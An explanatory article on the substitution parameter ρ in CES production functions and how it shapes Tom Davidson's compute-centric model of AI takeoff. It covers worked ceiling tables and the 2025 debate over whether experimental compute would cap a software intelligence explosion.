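# The substitution parameter and bottlenecks in Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff

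## What the substitution parameter measures

The substitution parameter, usually written ρ (rho), is a number in economists' production formulas that measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. In forecasts of artificial intelligence, it affects how much the remaining tasks limit total output if AI does most tasks at almost no cost. Those tasks might hardly limit output, which would then rise roughly in step with the supply of AI. Or they might limit it so much that a billion extra AI workers would add almost nothing, because output would depend on the scarcest kind of work.

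The substitution parameter plays a large part in a growth model that Tom Davidson published in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI introduced the accompanying website, the takeoff speeds playground, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Visitors to the site can change each parameter and see how the results differ.

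Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any work that the human brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely, so even a plumber's job includes some, such as working out what is wrong and choosing how to fix it. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people doing the task. The definition concerns what AI could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

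The model tracks progress between the milestones in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half as many operations doubles effective compute on the same chips. Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, and his simulations gave a median takeoff of about three years. The length of takeoff depends partly on ρ, which affects how much AI helps with AI research while it still can't do some of the work.

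### The CES function

Davidson's model combines inputs with a CES function. The letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution", and with two inputs the function is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and K and L are the quantities of the two inputs, traditionally capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and labour. The same formula can describe research inside an AI company. In that case, K is research compute (the computing power used for experiments), L is cognitive labour (thinking work by people or AI), and Y is the pace at which algorithms improve. Davidson later used the formula this way in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note.

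The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much K counts relative to L. Loosely, it is the fraction of tasks that K performs. Choosing units in which K and L both equal 1 today makes Y equal 1 today as well, whatever the values of α and ρ, so any later value of Y is a multiple of today's output.

The exponent ρ can take any value up to 1. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which carries the same information on another scale:

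σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to capital, a firm minimising its costs will use about σ per cent more labour per unit of capital. σ is large when the firm can easily swap one input for the other and near zero when it can hardly swap them at all. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ above 0) and complements when it is below 1 (ρ below 0). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models by Trammell and Korinek (2023), gives the conversion from σ to ρ as ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, but writes ε instead of σ. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

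Four values of ρ show how much ground the one formula covers.

At ρ = 1, the production function reduces to a weighted sum, Y = αK + (1 − α)L, so capital and labour are perfect substitutes. An extra unit of labour adds the same amount of output however little capital there is, and labour can produce output with no capital at all.

At ρ = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as ρ approaches 0 it turns into the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α). Here adding labour can raise output without limit, but with diminishing returns. If α is 0.5, then 100 times as much labour yields 10 times the output, and 10,000 times as much yields 100 times.

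At ρ = −1 the result is a weighted harmonic mean, which is also how average speed is calculated when the distance driven at each speed is fixed. If a driver covers half the distance of a journey in town and half on a motorway, the average speed cannot exceed twice the town speed, however fast the motorway half is, because the town half still takes the same time.

As ρ falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smaller of K and L. Economists call this the Leontief case. For example, a haulage firm with one lorry and one driver gains nothing from hiring a second driver for the same shift.

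### The ceiling

The journey in the example has a top speed because ρ is below 0, and every negative value of ρ produces a limit of the same kind. To find it, hold K at 1 and let L grow. A negative power of a large number is a small number, so the term L^ρ shrinks as labour becomes more plentiful. With ρ = −0.5, L^ρ equals 1 divided by the square root of L, which comes to 0.1 after a 100-fold increase in labour and 0.01 after a 10,000-fold increase. In the limit the labour term drops out of the bracket altogether. Only α remains, and output approaches:

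ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

Since α is less than 1 and the exponent is negative, the ceiling is always greater than 1. It is the highest multiple of today's output that adding labour alone could produce. For ρ above 0 the argument fails, because L^ρ then grows with L.

The table gives the ceiling for α = 0.5, the value Davidson assumes throughout the Forethought note. It also shows how much output a 100-fold increase in labour would yield.

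| ρ | σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | none |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ when ρ is close to 0. Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, although σ changes by less than 0.1. Yet with 100 times the labour, output is 6.0 at ρ = −0.2 and 7.7 at ρ = −0.1, so someone measuring output with ordinary error could struggle to tell which ceiling applies. When ρ = −1, a 100-fold increase in labour already produces nearly all of the possible gain.

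The ceiling also depends on the weight α, so a quoted ceiling is incomplete without it. At ρ = −0.2, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers it to about 6. Davidson calls α less important than ρ for his purposes, which is reasonable when the point is to compare values of ρ.

What the ceiling means also depends on what Y stands for. If Y is a country's output, a ceiling of 32 means that output can't exceed 32 times today's level until K grows. If Y is the pace of research, the same ceiling means that algorithms can improve at up to 32 times today's speed. This doesn't limit how good the algorithms eventually become, though progress may slow for other reasons, such as new ideas becoming harder to find. In both cases the ceiling rises in proportion to K, so doubling the capital or the research compute doubles it.

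### Two different bottlenecks

K and L can stand for almost any pair of inputs. In writing about AI, they have stood for two different pairs, each with its own bottleneck. The first pair is the cognitive tasks that AI can do and those it cannot. The second is cognitive labour as a whole and the physical inputs it uses, such as laboratory equipment or computing power.

Economists model the effect of unautomated tasks by dividing work into a large number of tasks and feeding the output of each into a CES function, just as K and L entered the two-input version. Once AI takes over a task, far more of it gets done, and if ρ is below 0, that task becomes less important to the total while the remaining tasks become more important. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* compares this to how education and healthcare, which are hard to automate, have grown as a share of the economy while agriculture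 has shrunk.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies this bottleneck on its own. The model has a fixed number of human researchers and a growing share of research tasks that AI can perform. If x is that share, then even unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks cannot raise research output above

(1 − x)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the researchers would produce without AI. This is the earlier ceiling formula with 1 − x in place of α, multiplied by a further 1/(1 − x). The extra factor appears because people move off the automated tasks and crowd onto the ones that are left. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks, about 370 when it can do 90%, and more than 130,000 when it can do 99%. So the limit can be severe for as long as a sizeable share of the work needs people, but better AI raises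 it without bound. Once AI can do every task, nothing remains on the human-only side to be scarce, and this bottleneck disappears.

Physical inputs are different, because AI cannot replace them with cognitive work, even as its range of skills grows. Building a house takes materials and machinery however well the builders plan. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which going from 100 billion AGIs (AIs that can do virtually all cognitive tasks) to 1 trillion might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two. Trammell and Korinek show more generally that even when machines can do all the work that people do, an input in fixed supply eventually limits output if it is a complement to the other inputs, and its share of income rises towards 100%.

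Such a limit may still matter little in practice. Trammell and Korinek think natural resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit in the foreseeable future, partly because they earn less than 5% of income today. In the CES formula, a smaller share means a higher ceiling on output. With ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 400 times current output when α is 0.05, compared with 4 times when α is 0.5. Full automation does not remove a physical bottleneck, but whether the bottleneck limits output soon depends on both α and ρ.

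In research on AI software, the physical input is the computing power for experiments. A company can use a chip to run an AI researcher, which adds to L, or to run that researcher's experiments, which draws on K. Better algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, so cognitive labour can grow enormously without any more chips. Tadepalli separates the two uses and counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so the model leaves open whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an acceleration that it otherwise allows.

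Davidson's 2023 model contains both bottlenecks. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In each function, AI gradually takes over cognitive tasks from people, and the tasks it has not yet taken over limit output. There is also a fixed fraction of tasks that only capital can do, or, in software research, only physical computing power for experiments. The capital tasks remain even after AI has automated every cognitive task. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GDP only about sixfold.

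The dispute that began in 2025 concerns the physical bottleneck in software research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) define σ as the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour, and ask whether the quality of algorithms could grow explosively soon after AI becomes able to do the research. The Forethought note concerns how much faster algorithms could improve if AI researchers were unlimited and computing power stayed fixed. In both, AI already does the cognitive labour, so the share of tasks that still needs people is no longer a variable.

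The same Greek letters are used for both kinds of substitution, so it is easy to apply a value for one to the other by mistake. How well extra automated coding makes up for scarce human judgement is a separate empirical question from how well extra researchers make up for scarce chips, and the CES function does not require the two values of ρ to be equal.

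## How the parameter works in Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's simulation advances in short time steps. At each step, the size of the largest AI training run so far determines which cognitive tasks AI can do. As AI takes over those tasks, research and the economy speed up, which makes the next training run larger. The size of the speed-up depends on ρ.

### The loop

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each of the three CES functions takes capital, human labour, effective compute and a level of automation as inputs. Total factor productivity is a further multiplier that represents anything else that raises output from the same inputs. Human labour and total factor productivity follow paths set outside the model, while capital, compute and automation carry over from the previous step.

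The first function gives world GDP. The second gives the amount of hardware research, which lets a dollar buy more computation, and the third gives the amount of software research, which makes algorithms more efficient. Their results come together in one product:

effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that a training run equivalent to 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms would produce AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and that one equivalent to 10^36 would produce AI that can do all of them.

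The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that more effective compute helps research in two ways. Larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks, and developers can run more copies of the AI on the tasks it already does. Rising GDP adds a slower feedback loop, because a richer world spends more on chips. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, after which spending on AI grows much faster.

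Faster research brings diminishing returns. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of computation per dollar. For software, he uses 1.25 doublings of efficiency, half the figure suggested by image recognition data. Cumulative spending takes longer to double as it grows, so a one-off jump in research speed produces a burst of progress that gradually fades.

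In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson reports that under his best-guess settings, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does nothing to speed up research or the economy, and about 5 years if it does.

### Why automated tasks lose importance

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does 100 times as much of each as people used to. The people who did that work move to the other half, doubling the amount done of each task there. If ρ were 0, the automated half would still account for 50% of the value of output. At ρ = −0.5, its share drops to about 12% and would keep shrinking towards zero as the number of AIs grew. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which whatever becomes cheap to produce takes up a smaller share of spending.

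As in the example, people in the model switch tasks immediately, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. Davidson thinks this is reasonable for an AI such as a coding assistant, which does part of a programmer's job and leaves more time for the rest, but wrong for one that replaces lorry drivers outright. While displaced workers retrained and looked for jobs, fewer people would be working on the remaining tasks, so progress would be slower than in the simulation. He expects the error to be small in AI research, where he doubts that AI will take over any whole job well before the others, and larger in the rest of the economy.

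### A worked example

A simplified version of the model shows how ρ affects partial automation. Suppose that all tasks are equally important and need no capital, that unlimited AI does a share f of them, and that people divide their labor evenly among the rest.

Output then cannot exceed Tadepalli's limit, which in terms of f and ρ is

ceiling = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

times the starting output. Moving people accounts for a factor of 1/(1 − f), and the flood of AI work on the automated tasks for the rest. At ρ = −0.5, the value Davidson uses, the exponent is −3.

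| Share of tasks automated | Gain from moving people alone | Ceiling at ρ = −1.25 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 | 8 | 64 |
| 75% | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 90% | 10 | 63 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The gain given by the formula approaches the gain from moving people alone as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Automation therefore brings some benefit even with the most severe bottleneck between cognitive tasks, provided that the displaced workers move to other tasks.

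Output can approach the larger ceilings in the table only with an enormous supply of AI. If AI does only 100 times as much of each automated task as people did, then at 90% automation output rises 68-fold with ρ = −0.5 and 75-fold with ρ = −0.2. These figures are similar, even though the ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000, because there is too little AI to get close to either ceiling. Davidson's model has far more. His best guesses imply enough computing power to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time anyone trains the first one, compared with tens of thousands of people who work on the software of leading AI systems. With that much AI, the remaining human tasks limit research, and ρ matters a great deal.

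The value of ρ mainly affects when the acceleration comes. By the formula, research can't reach ten times its starting speed until AI does about 32% of the tasks if ρ is −0.2, 54% if it is −0.5, and 72% if it is −1.25. The threshold approaches 90% as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Since the ceiling on research speed disappears once AI can do every task, a more negative ρ concentrates more of the speed-up in the last stretch of automation, leaving developers with less help from AI earlier in takeoff.

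In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson also estimates when the growth of AI inputs starts to add more to research than the growth of human investment does. In a Cobb-Douglas version of the model, which lacks these bottlenecks, this happens for both software and hardware research when AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks, and for spending on chips at about 45%. Bottlenecks raise these thresholds, and in a footnote Davidson guesses that 35% would be more realistic for software.

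### The values Davidson chose

The value of −0.5 applies to the bottleneck between cognitive tasks. Davidson based it on evidence he called only weakly relevant. It is also the playground's default for labour in research and development.

For the physical bottleneck, Davidson treated the economy and research very differently. Where he guessed that unlimited AGIs would raise GDP sixfold, he guessed that they would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. (A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* makes the GDP figure fourfold.)

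Davidson's reason was a thought experiment about uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. In it, billions of copies of the smartest people alive run at 100 times human speed. It seemed to him that they could speed up research and development a lot. They would raise GDP much less if they instead provided people with goods and services using only existing technology, because they would soon run short of factories, vehicles and buildings.

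The ceiling formula turns these guesses into values of ρ. Davidson gives capital a weight α of 0.5 in the production of goods and services, so a sixfold ceiling implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a fourfold ceiling implies −0.5. For hardware research he sets α at 0.3, so a 100-fold ceiling implies a ρ of about −0.26. The smaller weight accounts for much of the difference between the sixfold and 100-fold ceilings. If α were 0.3 and ρ kept its value from the sixfold case, the ceiling would be about 22-fold.

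The thought experiment about uploads makes it plausible that research depends less on equipment than the economy does. It can't establish whether the ceiling for research is 20, 100 or 1,000, because nobody has observed a billion fast minds sharing a fixed set of laboratories. It also treats all research alike, although a chip designer waiting for a test batch and a programmer waiting for a training run face different shortages.

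For software research, where the physical input is computing power for experiments, Davidson gave no figure for the limit. The summary describes the limit as part of the model, but according to a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments. That report still contains unfinished notes, so the footnote may be left over from an earlier version.

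### How much the results depend on ρ

To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different parameter values drawn from Davidson's ranges. In the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the playground site, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs that reach full automation this century range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date at which AI could automate all cognitive tasks is 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for AGI. These 2023 forecasts rest on what Davidson then believed about training costs and investment.

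The CES version gives a slower takeoff than a Cobb-Douglas model because the tasks that AI can't do hold back progress more. The 12-year run without any AI contribution sets a rough upper bound on the delay from the labour parameter. No matter how negative that ρ is, people can still move to the remaining tasks, so automation still shortens takeoff somewhat.

Davidson also ranked the parameters by how much they affect takeoff speed. The bottleneck from unautomated cognitive tasks in research came sixth. The five above it, in order, were the compute needed to train AGI, the gap between 20% and 100% automation, the penalty for running many research projects in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier research is to automate than other work. Neither bottleneck from physical capital was in the top seven.

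ρ could still matter a lot despite ranking sixth. The test in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the published code, moves one parameter at a time from a conservative to an aggressive value and keeps the others at their best guesses. A parameter with a narrow range will rank low even if the results are very sensitive to it, and the test doesn't measure the effect of changing two parameters together. Epoch AI described the analysis as superficial. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, also leaves the choice open by letting users set the strength of complementarity between AI and human inputs, and adds a cost for expanding computing power and other capital quickly.

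### New tasks

Davidson's list of tasks is fixed, but people keep inventing new kinds of work. If AI can't do the new work at first, people will still have something to do after AI has mastered every task on the 2020 list. Davidson proposed that anyone who expects this could lower ρ, so that automated tasks lose importance faster, or count the new tasks when estimating how much compute AGI will need.

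Lowering ρ partly reproduces the effect that a steady supply of new human work might have. Going from −0.5 to −1.25 cuts the ceiling from 8 to 3.5 at 50% automation, and from 1,000 to 63 at 90%. But a lower ρ also makes automation less useful from the first task, before any new work has appeared. And since the ceiling disappears at 100% automation for every value of ρ, no value can represent tasks that appear after AI can do all the original ones.

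The second adjustment has to cover those tasks, which makes it circular. The number of new tasks depends on how long AGI takes to arrive, so users would need to estimate the arrival date before they could enter the training requirement, even though they are using the model to estimate that date.

Davidson concludes that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. A wider gap between 20% and 100% automation makes the 20% milestone easier to reach, so AI starts helping with research earlier. But three changes to the best-guess settings together reverse this result: widening the gap from 10,000-fold to 10-million-fold, lowering ρ for research labour from −0.5 to −1.25, and removing the option of making up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer. Takeoff then becomes slower and AGI arrives later, although the compute needed to train AGI is unchanged.

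Because all three settings change at once, the run can't show how much of the delay comes from ρ. It shows that Davidson's conclusion holds only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't change the other parameters. New kinds of human work probably would change them, since they would make AI less useful in research and raise the requirements for full automation. Lowering ρ is a reasonable way to test how much a forecast depends on bottlenecks, but it poorly describes an economy that keeps creating work AI can't do.

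### The same bottleneck in US growth data

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) start from the same kind of CES function and fit their model to US data, but they handle new work differently. Their tasks are broad and permanent, and progress consists of new ways to do them. Tilling the soil, for example, was done first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and then with a satellite-guided tractor. They point out that when tasks are complements, adding a new one could easily reduce output, because the new task can hold up the rest.

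Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1 and describe it as substantially below 1, which puts ρ well below 0. They also cite an estimate by Young (2025) of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, equivalent to a ρ between −1.5 and −1. That range implies stronger bottlenecks than Davidson's −0.5, but it describes capital and labour as a whole. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the one between tasks whenever firms can shift tasks from workers to machines.

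In Jones and Tonetti's account of the past, the productivity of machines at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster since 1950 than that of workers at theirs. Yet if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, and machines had improved just as fast, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines that keep improving at a fixed set of tasks are soon limited by the tasks they don't do. The 87% figure depends on knowing which tasks businesses automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti measured by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this step "heroic".

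They then let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation, as in Davidson's loop. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that depend on people.

Davidson's substitution parameter has the same sign as Jones and Tonetti's, but his takeoff takes a few years. Much of the difference comes from how fast AI takes over tasks and how much of each task it then does. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace of automation from decades of data. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself yields no gain, and the benefit builds up as the machine improves. Davidson ties the pace to the size of training runs, which can grow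 several-fold in a year, and the AIs in his model soon far outnumber the researchers they replace.

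## The argument that compute caps AI research, and the replies

Epoch AI's newsletter issue *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the case for a compute bottleneck in only a few paragraphs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote it, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum. They mainly argue that AI will add more to the economy by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. The obvious exception is AI that improves AI, since a software intelligence explosion could make research worth far more than its present share of the economy suggests.

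If researchers' effort were the only input, Erdil and Barnett thought, such an explosion might be about as likely as not. But research also needs data from experiments, which run on chips. Davidson restated their argument in the Forethought note of April 2025. It has four steps:

1. AI progress needs experiments, and experiments need compute.
2. A CES function with ρ below 0 describes how compute and cognitive labour combine.
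3. Estimates of ρ from other industries are a fair guide to its value in AI research.
4. On those estimates, AI software can improve at most five or six times as fast as today until developers get more chips.

The figure in the last step comes from Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of −0.43 and, with α at 0.5, a ceiling of 5. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4, which raises the ceiling to nearly 6.

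Epoch AI argued that with σ at 0.7, the explosion would fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". This limits how far software gets, whereas Davidson's ceiling limits how fast it improves. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch had derived its limit. One possible derivation uses diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the efficiency of software three times, and that AI labour grows in step with efficiency. Progress then accelerates only while a 1% increase in labour speeds up research by more than a third of 1%. At σ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, progress stops accelerating once labour has grown about fivefold.

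Davidson also gives a wider range of economic estimates, with ρ from −1.2 to −0.15. The range comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which put σ between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. Natalia Coelho pointed out in an online thread that these were values of σ and converted them to ρ. The ceiling is about 2 when ρ is −1.2 and about 100 when ρ is −0.15, so the range alone doesn't settle whether compute would stop an explosion early.

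Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research itself and described their evidence as low-quality. They still thought it was enough to make an explosion the less likely outcome by default.

### Experiments and compute

The intuitive case for a bottleneck is that researchers can't tell from first principles which machine learning ideas will work, so they have to try them. Extra AI researchers could design better experiments and waste less compute, but eventually they would be making the best use of the chips they had. Progress would then slow, because each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last.

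Epoch AI reports that, among fields of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest improvement in algorithms, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments probably matter, but it can't show whether extra researchers could make up for a lack of them. A University of Chicago team studied the question more directly by reviewing past advances and running small tests. The team reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions.

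Davidson replies that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A software explosion would therefore increase both research labour and the number of experiments, whereas the sceptical argument treats the number of experiments as fixed.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those whose size is a set fraction of the largest training run. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments if developers use the gain to train more capable models. In the Forethought note, Davidson gives two reasons for doubting this argument. He says that researchers might learn enough from ever smaller experiments, and that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without progress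 slowing. The Chicago team's findings count against the first reason, at least for the kinds of advance that people have found so far. The second depends on how far the number fell, which nobody in the debate measured.

### The choice of formula

In a CES function with ρ below 0, the scarcest input limits research output, however plentiful the other inputs are. Davidson suggests that AI research may offer several separate routes to better AI, so that one good route would be enough. AI researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, or generate better training data with existing models. They might also improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Each route would have its own ρ, and developers would choose the one on which abundant labour helped most.

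This would allow an intelligence explosion only if the best route could yield a lot of progress. Better scaffolding could bring rapid gains and then stop helping, leaving developers with the routes that need large experiments.

Davidson also argues that a negative ρ can't be right in the extreme. With infinitely many AIs, some could do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, and cognitive labour would replace compute altogether. He accepts that this isn't feasible, but the thought experiment shows that the ceiling in the formula is an approximation. It might still hold over any range that matters in practice.

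### Estimates from other industries

Several replies concern the use of manufacturing data. Most estimates of σ cover short periods, and those that cover longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because a firm with a sudden surplus of workers soon runs short of equipment, but over the years finds new ways of working that suit the inputs it has. Cobb-Douglas, with ρ at 0, describes long-run growth fairly well. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks, so the long-run estimates would apply almost immediately. But if finding better ways of working itself requires experiments, compute would still limit the speed of reorganisation.

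The estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. With α at 0.5, doubling labour raises output by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0, so it is hard to tell from changes of that size whether a ceiling exists. This weakens the case for a cap of five or six, but it doesn't show that the true cap is higher, since the formula could also overstate output at the extremes.

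The data also cover only the effect of having more workers, while an explosion would bring smarter and faster ones too. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers to imagine a company where everyone was as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast. On the manufacturing estimate, even unlimited superintelligent labour could speed up progress by at most five or six times. Eight guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence, but anyone who accepts that cap has to think the median guess is too high.

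### How low the cap could be

Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on his own thinking and on conversations with AI researchers about what a company could do with unlimited cognitive labour. Such a company could come up with much better ideas, optimise every part of its software, learn more from small experiments and stop unpromising ones early. A washing machine factory has much less to gain from optimising everything, and it has no equivalent of a small experiment.

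With α at 0.5, a cap of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.3 and a cap of 30 to about −0.2. Davidson uses this relationship to conclude that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The range is mostly his judgement about the cap converted into values of ρ, so it isn't independent evidence for that judgement. He acknowledges that a sceptic could reasonably think the cap is low.

Davidson's report with Daniel Eth, published earlier in 2025, assumed that ρ was 0, which he now thinks is probably a little too high. He argues that the difference hardly matters early in an explosion, when AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but matters a great deal from about 100,000 times. The table gives the pace of research, as a multiple of today's, for two values of α.

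| Increase in labour | ρ = −0.2, α = 0.5 | ρ = 0, α = 0.5 | ρ = −0.2, α = 0.67 | ρ = 0, α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10.4 | 32 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| 100,000 times | 20 | 316 | 5.8 | 45 |
| Unlimited | 32 | no ceiling | about 7 | no ceiling |

Davidson's claim holds for the first tenfold increase in labour. With 1,000 times the labour and α at 0.5, progress is three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. The lower ρ affects acceleration sooner than it affects speed. With the diminishing returns assumed earlier (three doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research) and α still at 0.5, progress stops accelerating after a 32-fold increase in labour if ρ is −0.2, but keeps accelerating indefinitely if ρ is 0.

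The early stage could also be very short. If developers ran AI researchers on even a thousandth of the world's computing power at the arrival of AGI in Davidson's 2023 model, labour would immediately pass the 100,000-fold mark. Large numbers of researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so the effective increase would be smaller, but perhaps still large enough for ρ to matter.

With α at 0.67, even a ρ of −0.2 puts the cap in the range Davidson calls implausible. Keeping the cap at 30 with this higher α would require a ρ of about −0.12. His range for ρ therefore can't be combined with someone else's estimate of α.

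He very tentatively puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no added hardware. Epoch AI puts recent software progress at three- to fourfold a year, so an explosion would require eight to ten times today's pace, sustained for the whole year. A cap of five or six would rule that out. A cap of 32 would allow it, but at ρ = −0.2 reaching that pace would take roughly 300 to 1,000 times today's labour, and more as ideas became harder to find.

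In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden later gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here includes both hardware and software gains at recent rates. If each contributes three- to fourfold a year, Davidson's 100,000-fold threshold amounts to four or five years of progress, so the two sets of numbers are broadly consistent. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* again rejects a sudden acceleration driven by software, mostly because of limits on experimental compute and real-world data.

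### Compute or near-frontier experiments

A commenter on the Forethought note's copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum, criticized the CES argument on the grounds that the two inputs have already grown at very different rates. Since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, compute for AI experiments had grown roughly 100-million-fold. The number of people working on frontier AI had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold, and by less after allowing for the difficulty of working in parallel. If ρ were far below 0, one of the inputs should already have become a hard limit.

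Suppose that compute has grown 100,000 times more than labour since 2012, and that the two now matter equally. The formula then implies that, at ρ = −0.4, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%. Even at ρ = −0.2, the speed-up would have been only about 6%. Both figures are hard to believe, given how few researchers there were at the time.

Another commenter replied that compute had also become far cheaper while wages had risen. Companies would then have bought much more compute per researcher unless the two inputs were perfect complements, so estimating σ requires comparing the change in quantities with the change in prices. That is correct, and it means that spending data can test a proposed value of σ. At σ = 0.7, a 100-fold fall in the relative price of compute should raise the amount per researcher about 25-fold, which would cut spending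 on compute relative to wages to a quarter of its earlier level. The first commenter had already objected that AI companies plainly weren't spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute.

Davidson found the criticism persuasive as far as raw compute was concerned, and said that ρ for compute should be above −0.2. He then fell back on the version in which near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. If a near-frontier experiment uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run, the number that a company can afford is

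E = 100 × total compute ÷ compute in the largest training run

Training runs have grown along with total compute, so E has changed much less than compute has. Davidson guessed that E had fallen slightly over the decade, while effective research labour had grown about tenfold. With a tenfold change and a ρ of −0.4, experiments become more of a bottleneck but extra researchers are still useful, which he thought was roughly realistic. The growth in training runs also explains why companies keep buying so much compute, since they need more just to keep E constant.

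This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that a fall in near-frontier experiments would have slowed progress if they were a bottleneck. Ten times the labour could easily have offset a small fall, but a large one would be much harder to explain away. One commenter doubted that individual companies had cut back at all, and argued that a company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the full run. Someone replied, without being confident, that the largest runs used far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute in 2015 and use a bigger share today.

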